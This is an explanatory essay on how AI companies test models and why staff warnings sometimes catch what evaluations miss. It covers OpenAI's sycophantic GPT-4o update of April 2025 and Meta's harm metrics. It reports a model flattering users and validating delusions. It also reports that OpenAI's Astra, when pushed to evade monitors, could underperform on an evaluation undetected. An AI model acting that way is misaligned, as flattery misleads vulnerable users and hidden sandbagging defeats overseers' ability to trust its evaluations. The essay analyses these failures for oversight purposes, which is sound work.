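# Why safety staff at AI companies may raise alarms about risks that their employers' evaluations failed to find

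## How AI companies test their models, and who raises concerns

AI companies test new models before releasing them and usually keep testing them afterwards. Much of this testing consists of evaluations, which are repeatable tests that produce a score or a pass or fail. The companies also employ safety staff to find or reduce harm. These staff occasionally warn of a danger that the evaluations did not show. Some of these warnings have proved right, some have proved wrong, and others are still unresolved. Well-documented cases have come from OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Microsoft and Meta.

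### The usual checks before a launch

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full account of how OpenAI tests model updates. OpenAI published it after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. The model, GPT-4o, had by then received five major updates in about a year. For each update, engineers try many small changes to the training separately, combine them in a single candidate and test that candidate.

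OpenAI scores its models on test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. It calls these tests offline evaluations and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, also spend a good deal of time using the model. OpenAI calls these expert spot checks "vibe checks" and uses them to catch what the automated tests might miss. The checks rely on judgement and taste. Two testers will rarely take the same path through a conversation, and they produce no scores to compare with earlier results, so the checks are not evaluations in the strict sense.

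Some safety evaluations are blocking, meaning that a failure should stop the launch. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested how the model answered questions about suicide or health. It had tests for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.

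OpenAI also uses red teaming for its most capable models and for products that bring new risks. In red teaming, its own staff and outsiders try to make the system fail or do harm, checking for known dangers and looking for unknown ones. OpenAI lists red teaming under safety evaluations, but it is closer to the spot check because testers are free to follow a hunch.

OpenAI runs the A/B test last, after the safety checks. It gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

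In that system, a failed safety evaluation could block a launch. The people in charge could also delay a launch because of an unfavourable spot check or A/B test, but they did not have to. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and to act on qualitative signals even when the A/B figures looked good. This promise is hard for outsiders to check because it concerns how people inside the company will weigh evidence.

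### Tests for severe risks

Companies run a separate set of tests for catastrophic risks under a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

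OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, each of which has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. If doubt remains, the company can order what it calls a deep dive, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study by an outside body. The evaluations for biological weapons follow the five stages of making one, from idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to get close to what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to draw out its abilities.

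The framework's scope is limited in ways that matter for staff warnings. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that it can be measured. The framework covers an update only if the new version could plausibly cross a threshold, so it would ordinarily exclude a change to a model's manner that doesn't affect its abilities. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in the 2025 revision, saying it did not fit the criteria for severe harm.

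OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, but in May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI intends to comply with Californian and European law, and it lists harmful manipulation among its risks. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its method for assessing this risk is at an early stage, and it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than evaluation before release.

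Tests for severe risks can change how a company guards a model without keeping it off the market. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a model named Astra performed well enough in OpenAI's preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and planned tests by government agencies and independent organisations. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed that it had reached Critical. By then OpenAI was also rewriting its rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

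Anthropic has loosened the link between testing and launch more openly. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a highly capable model in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

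Testing now also starts earlier than it did in 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Once staff begin to use the model, the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. In *Safety overview* (2026), its summary for the Astra launch, OpenAI reported that it now runs a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use. It also reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected.

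### The safety staff and what they see

Model-behaviour staff do the spot checks. They read and hold many conversations with the model, and they notice shifts in tone that no one has written a test for. Red-teamers spend their days provoking the model, so they see its worst behaviour and know how much persistence each failure took, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't show. The specialists who write the severe-risk evaluations, including biologists and security researchers, know which risks their tests cover poorly.

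Alignment researchers look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as a model exceeding its permissions to finish a task. Part of their evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer. For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often the model's behaviour was flagged. Security staff monitor who can access the model and which networks it can reach. Platform-integrity staff handle complaints and investigate misuse once the product is public, so they often see individual cases of a harm before it appears in any statistic.

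How a company organizes its safety staff affects who can see risks across subjects. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). TNW described advantages and drawbacks of both arrangements. A central team can see across subjects, but warnings sent to it may be filed away without action. Specialists who sit with the engineers are close to the system but also to the pressure to ship it.

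Access to results also matters, because employees can hardly dispute an assessment they haven't seen. Anthropic has committed to showing its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation that followed, with exceptions for highly sensitive material.

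### Who takes the launch decision

Safety staff normally advise the executives who decide whether to deploy a model. At OpenAI, results from tests for severe risks go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from several departments. The group recommends whether to deploy the model and with what safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

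At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects deployment. They send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it. The full report comes out every three to six months, not with every model, but Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

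In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives. These criticisms have merit, but giving advisers a veto would only shift the problem to them, since they can also misread the evidence.

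### Alarms, misses and false alarms

An alarm is a concern that an employee raises with someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company. Escalation means passing the concern up to people with the authority to stop or change something. OpenAI lists employee escalation among the ways it detects safety incidents, along with automated monitoring and user complaints.

A miss is a real risk that the company's evaluations did not find. A false alarm is a warning about a risk that turns out to be nonexistent or minor. A miss can occur without any alarm if the staff also overlooked the risk.

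It is often hard to tell whether an alarm was justified. If a company responds by adding a safeguard and no harm follows, the safeguard may have worked, or there may never have been a danger. If the company ignores the alarm and no harm follows, that may be luck. Some alarms therefore stay unproven for years, and it would be a mistake to count them as either right or wrong.

### Where staff and evaluations part ways

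Companies can only test for risks that somebody has thought of, so a person using the model may notice one that no test covers. For example, a tester might find that an AI homework tutor talks pupils out of asking their teachers for help. A new test would close the gap, but it is easy to write only after someone has described the behaviour.

In other cases the company has a test, but it measures the wrong thing. Every evaluation uses a proxy for something harder to observe, and scores on the proxy can stay high while the real thing gets worse. A travel assistant might earn excellent ratings because customers rate it right after the chat, days before they discover that the hotel it recommended has closed. Staff who read the later complaints will disagree with the score but will have trouble using the company's own figures to show that it is misleading.

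A test may also cover the right risk but be too short or too weak to find it. For example, testers might spend two afternoons failing to get a poison recipe out of a chatbot, when a persistent user could get it in two weeks. Their result shows only that they couldn't get the recipe in two afternoons. The people who ran the test usually understand this limit better than those who read the result, so when they raise concerns, they may be more worried about the testing schedule than about the model.

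The danger can lie outside what the company tests. Its evaluations of the model may be sound, while the problem is in the product around the model, the computers it runs on, or a stage of development that nobody thought of as a launch. A firm could check every answer a medical chatbot gives and never examine the pharmacy software that turns those answers into orders. Use inside the company was one such gap. As late as July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was asking OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. This situation overlaps with the absence of a test, but the remedies differ. A missing test calls for asking the model something new, while this gap requires the company to broaden its idea of what needs testing.

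Finally, the test may find the problem and someone in authority may override the result. For example, an evaluation shows that a voice assistant gives parents adult medicine doses for small children, and the head of product ships it on the promised date anyway. The failure here is in the decision, and a better test would not have helped. Staff who protest are repeating what the evaluation showed, so their protest is not evidence that they can see risks that tests miss. Real cases can mix the types. The most awkward mix occurs when the evaluations look clean and managers override a warning that came from a spot check. Then the evaluations missed something and the decision was also wrong, though the managers could say with some justification that all the numbers they had supported it.

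## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update is a clear case of a risk that a company had no test for. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about the model before the launch.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and published little about it, though Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the new version was more intelligent and had a better personality. Complaints began almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told by ChatGPT that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech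 Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety testing of a later model, explains that a system prompt is quick to change but affects a model's answers less than further training does. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version. The switch took about 24 hours and reached all users by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing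 weirdo* (2025).

The testers who disliked the April update had noticed an extreme form of a fault that the older model already had. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and one of those was the March version that OpenAI had just brought back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

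### How training produced the flattery

To build a chat model, OpenAI takes a model that has learned from a large body of text, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

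For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

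An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If engineers give the thumbs signal 30% of the weight and the primary signal the rest, the frank answer wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If they instead keep only the primary signal and make a different change, perhaps to the training data, that adds one point to the flattering answer's total, the frank answer wins by 8 to 6. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, so an engineer who tested each change separately would have missed the problem.

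The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI saw that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects.

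Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside OpenAI, suspects in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that the company trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs ratings and used its predictions as a reward. Reward models normally learn from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer. Lambert thinks the resulting reward was too easy to earn, so training pushed the model towards whatever attracted approval. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, which is always the case with thumbs ratings in ChatGPT.

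### What the checks showed

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. One of these, known internally as "HH", did best in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those of the model's behaviour, and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

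The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. It relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, counting approvals will make the flattery look like an improvement. The test also recorded people's first reactions, and compliments that are pleasant at first may become tiresome or harmful after a month. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

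No launch test measured sycophancy, although the risk was well known. A researcher had described it in 2021, Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec told its models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI was working on sycophancy evaluations at the time, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the launch process yet.

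OpenAI staff had worried for years about users relying emotionally on chatbots. In 2020, some users of Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, depended on it to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. When Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

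In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may chat more, so the finding does not prove that heavy use is harmful, but it was a reason not to treat more frequent use as a sign of a better model.

The remaining check was the hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts. Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

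### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. A week later it said that this had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had been picking up on something its other measurements missed. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

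OpenAI could also have postponed the launch for a week, collected the conversations that bothered the testers and made a rough test out of them. Or it could have run one of the public sycophancy tests that Georgetown Law lists, though a test of whether a model agrees with people's opinions might not have caught extravagant praise. ChatGPT already had a working model, so a short delay would have done little harm. The need for a delay is easier to see in hindsight, however. Lambert points out that slightly odd models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them.

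The Times and OpenAI disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to HH's good performance figures when it decided to release the update.

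Some retellings go further than the Times did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that the Model Behavior team warned against the release and that management approved it anyway to put engagement first. In the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team disliked the model and that its view did not prevail, but they do not report that the team asked anyone to stop the launch.

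Both accounts could be true. Staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a finding of the hands-on tests, and "tone and style" may have been a mild summary of the same complaint. Both accounts are also likely to be biased. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing failure and looked better if nobody had identified the problem in advance. The employees spoke to the Times after everyone knew what was wrong with the model, and people can easily misremember vague unease as a precise warning. The Slack channel is the best evidence that staff had named the problem, and its messages would show what they wrote and when. Even by OpenAI's account, the company knew before the launch that some of its experts had doubts, and it released the model anyway.

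### Why the numbers won

An executive who hears that a model feels slightly off does not learn how serious the fault is, how often it occurs or whether the previous model had it too. An A/B test gives a definite answer, but to a narrower question. Lambert argues that AI researchers are trained to improve scores and naturally trust a measurement over a gut feeling. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before the release. With that many, it is easy to assume they cover everything important.

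The testers probably weakened their objection by presenting it as a complaint about tone, which sounds like a matter of taste. If they had reported that the model was breaking the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, the executives would have had to explain why they were ignoring their own rule. The executives were also free to overrule a spot check.

The numbers also supported what the product team wanted. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for him. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defends this measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. Some respected people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees and blames errors in training and evaluation. He says the people who train model behaviour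 at the leading companies are not thinking about user retention at all.

He may be right about the trainers, but the company could have selected for flattery without anyone intending it. If engineers produce many versions of a model and managers favour the one people return to most, a flattering version has an advantage.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to spot checks and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Most importantly, it promised to block launches based on qualitative signals. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

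There is good evidence that OpenAI added the tests. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 on an offline evaluation where lower is better. A model trained against a score will tend to do well on a test that uses similar scoring, so the results from real conversations are more informative. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

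OpenAI soon used its new tests to defend another personality change. Users had found GPT-5 too formal, so the company made it warmer and announced that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. A user who quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before. The fault is trivial, but it shows that people can still notice changes that a sycophancy score misses.

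In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The tests it described in 2026 are more demanding than a set of single questions. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test that simulates a difficult user who keeps talking to the model, and checks every reply. The new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the difference could have been due to chance. OpenAI also reviewed the safety of the model's answers during online experiments and found no increase in bad ones. It released the model and promised to look into why the two kinds of test disagreed. Including this safety review was a real improvement on April 2025, when the online test showed only whether people liked the model. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same kind of simulated conversation and reports better results than for the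 previous model.

OpenAI also has a new check that uses real conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had the new model write a new final answer to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations, then used software to label the results. Real conversations cover situations that test designers wouldn't think of, but the labels only cover kinds of harm already defined. The card has no separate heading for sycophancy, though OpenAI may count some of it under other kinds of misbehaviour.

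Independent studies also suggest that the models have improved. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing declining use. Officials had also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

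It is much less clear whether OpenAI has kept its promise about qualitative signals. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, but that is a formal test, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if expert testers disliked a model that had passed every such test. There is also no well-known case of OpenAI holding back an update because of its testers' impressions, but that proves little, since a company has no particular reason to publicise a model it decided not to release.

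The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI could make its promise easier to check by reporting, with each new model, whether its expert testers had objected and how it responded.

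## Meta's measures of harm and its own user surveys

OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, but some years earlier Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was constantly measuring harmful content. Its quarterly reports showed very little of it. But when Instagram's own researchers asked users about the past week, about half reported a bad experience. Arturo Béjar, a former head of safety engineering at Facebook, warned the company's leaders that the published measure might be missing most of what hurt people.

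### What prevalence counts

Meta estimates what percentage of content views on Facebook or Instagram are of content that breaks its rules, and calls this percentage prevalence. If five views in every 10,000 are of rule-breaking content, the prevalence is 0.05%. Although prevalence measures a whole platform rather than one AI model, it serves much the same purpose as an evaluation. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021), the prevalence of bullying and harassment was 0.05–0.06% on Instagram and 0.14–0.15% on Facebook.

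There are good reasons to count views. Content does harm when people see it, as Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains, and one post may go viral while another goes unread. Counting removals would be worse, because a company could remove a great deal of bad content and still miss most of it. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reported that the company's software had found over 97% of the hate speech Meta removed before any user complained. It admitted that this rate did not show what Meta had missed, and called prevalence the company's most important metric. Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says that independent advisers found the company's metrics reasonable for measuring violations, but also wanted users to have more say in how Facebook makes its rules.

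Bullying is hard to count in this way because an insult and a joke between friends can look identical. Meta therefore sometimes waits for a report from the person affected before it removes anything. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* notes that the bullying figure covers only content that Meta removes without a user report. The figure therefore leaves out cases that only the victim could recognise.

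### The survey of bad experiences

Béjar ran the teams responsible for Facebook users' safety from 2009 to 2015. He told a US Senate subcommittee that his daughter and her friends had faced unwanted sexual advances and harassment since they were 14 (Béjar 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*). He returned to the company in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team to find out why. The tools his old team had built for bullied teenagers were gone, and nobody on the new team knew about the earlier work.

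In November 2020 Béjar and his colleagues proposed that Instagram set goals for reducing "bad experiences" as users defined them. Béjar recalls in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023) that managers did not adopt the whole plan but gave the team more resources, which it used to create the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) and a survey based on it. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary of the research by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the survey went to almost 240,000 Instagram users.

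According to Meta's internal slides on the survey, which became a court exhibit in 2024, researchers collected the answers in the summer of 2021. They asked each respondent about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22. Respondents could say that each problem had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had not happened. Overall, 51.6% of respondents, and 54.1% of those aged 13 to 15, had encountered at least one of their five problems in the past week.

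The 51.6% figure is a poor measure of harm. The 22 problems included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so some of those respondents had only been irritated. But respondents weren't all asked about all 22 problems, and the share would have been higher if they had been.

The answers about specific problems are more useful. Béjar testified that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In the same age group, 26% had witnessed discrimination, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta whistleblower says company has long ignored how it sexually endangers children* (2023). About one in five had seen unwanted nudity, and about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. These last two figures come from Digibangla Tech's *Meta Survey Signals Safety Concerns for Teen Instagram Users* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on court filings.

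Béjar first gave a much higher figure for sexual advances, 24.4%. He had taken it from a table that company researchers gave him, without knowing that its percentages for each age group covered only people who had reported at least one bad experience. Since 54.1% of the youngest group had done so, the share of the whole group is 24.4% of 54.1%, or about 13%. The same correction lowers his figure for young teenagers who felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts from 39.4% to about 21%, the number Malwarebytes reports. His figure for those who had been bullied falls from 21.8% to about 12%. His Senate testimony corrected only the figure for sexual advances. The original figures were nearly twice the corrected ones, but 13% in a single week is still very high.

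Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that these were answers to a survey, not a review of posts. He also said that the survey did not precisely define an unwanted advance, according to a Wall Street Journal article that afridaynews (2023) reposted. The survey did leave the term undefined, asking only, "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" A clumsy compliment from a classmate and a stranger's demand for nude photographs would both count. Classmates can't account for much of the total, though, because 93.8% of the advances that respondents of all ages described came from people they did not know. A more serious weakness is that the survey asked for age last, and only 67.5% of respondents got that far. The teenagers who finished may have differed from those who gave up.

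### Why both figures can be right

A tiny prevalence can go with a large survey result because prevalence is a share of views, while the survey result is a share of users. Suppose that 0.05% of views break the rules and that a person sees 3,500 items a week (an invented figure). That person will see an average of 3,500 × 0.0005 = 1.75 rule-breaking items a week. If every view carries the same risk, the chance of seeing none is 0.9995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 17%, so about 83% of people would see at least one. Meta could truthfully report that 99.95% of views were clean in a week when most of its users saw something that broke the rules.

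Bad content is unlikely to be spread so evenly. If a tenth of users received all of it, each would see an average of 17.5 such items a week, but the prevalence would still be 0.05%. An executive who knew only the prevalence could not tell whether bad content was a mild nuisance for most users or constant abuse of a few.

The survey results do not prove that Meta's figures were false. More than 30 states sued the company, and their complaint made a similar comparison, according to Social Media Today. Meta reported that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained hate speech, while 19.3% of Instagram users in an older internal survey, known as TRIPS, said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. But a prevalence of 0.1% would expose about 97% of users to hate speech in a week, far more than the survey found, if each user had 3,500 views and the hate speech were spread evenly. The states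 had a stronger case in complaining that Meta published the reassuring figure and left out the survey.

The two measures also differ in what counts as harm. When Béjar first worked at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems that users reported did not technically break any rule. In half of the cases that teenagers described as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. Béjar gives the example of his daughter, who posted about cars on Instagram and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her deeply, but it was well within the rules, so it did not count as harmful in the prevalence figure, which Meta could have reduced to zero without removing the comment.

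The 90% figure is old, and it comes from Facebook users who complained. In 2021, Béjar told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company didn't know how much of what users experienced as harassment or racism broke its rules. The 90% figure is still a strong reason to suspect that only a small part did.

Private messages widen the gap further. Respondents said that 68.6% of unwanted sexual advances reached them in a direct message or chat. A message to one teenager adds at most one view to a very large total, so even many such messages would hardly change the percentage.

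User reports also missed most bad experiences. Béjar calculated that of the 51% of Instagram users who had a bad experience in a given week, 1% reported it, and that Meta took the content down in 2% of those reports. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would see the content removed. If the 51% comes from BEEF, as it seems to, part of this drop is expected, because the figure includes problems such as app crashes that nobody would report as abuse. But a company that used reports to measure harassment would still count only a small fraction of it.

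### What Béjar told the executives

Béjar emailed Zuckerberg on the evening of 5 October 2021 and copied in three other leaders, including Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. He had checked the email with several colleagues, some of them senior, before sending it. He praised the company's work on prevalence, gave the survey figures and wrote that he might be wrong. He asked the company to find out which content was causing bad experiences and how much of it broke the rules, and to design features to discourage bad behaviour without relying on removal.

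According to Béjar, Sandberg sympathized with his daughter but proposed nothing, and Mosseri asked to meet, and later did. Zuckerberg never replied, which Béjar found unusual. The timing may have been a factor, since Frances Haugen, a former employee, had testified against the company in Congress that same day. Two years later, Béjar and the teenagers he knew still could not find a way for a minor to tell Instagram that a conversation contained unwanted sexual advances.

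Béjar had a large survey and years of experience, but he got little further than the OpenAI testers who disliked the flattering model and had only an impression to offer. He attributes this to how Meta manages its staff. Once the company adopts a metric, it rewards employees for improving it and uses it to help decide how many people work in each department. If he is right, no one at Meta had a target for reducing harms that prevalence did not capture, even if many users reported them in a survey.

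To make survey results count in the same way, he wants regulators to require social media companies to ask teenagers regularly about harassment and sexual advances, and to publish the answers every quarter, as they do their financial results. A company that did this alone would look worse than competitors that had never asked, so a rule for the whole industry makes sense.

### Haugen's documents

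Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal company research to the Wall Street Journal and Congress. She argued that Facebook and Instagram put profits over safeguards for minors (CT Mirror, 2023). In one of her examples, Instagram's recommendations could quickly lead a young user from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia. Many of the posts along the way would break no rule, so a count of posts that break the rules would miss the harm done by the sequence.

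Zuckerberg replied that critics had used the documents to "construct a false narrative". Meta could dispute what the findings meant, but its own researchers had produced much of the material.

### Research on virtual reality

Two former Meta researchers say the company reacted to Haugen by controlling what its staff could find out. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage both studied safety in virtual reality (VR), where users wear a headset and meet other people in a simulated world. They testified to the Senate in September 2025, and five other current and former employees contributed to their disclosure.

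*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) describes an early survey in which 44% of VR users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. Much of this was rudeness, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Sattizahn says Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to have. He also says that lawyers reviewed every stage of the work, and that Meta told him to erase evidence that adults in Germany had demanded sexual acts and nude photos from children. PBS News (2025) reports that a teenage boy in one German interview described sexual propositions from strangers, and that Sattizahn says his supervisor ordered the recording deleted.

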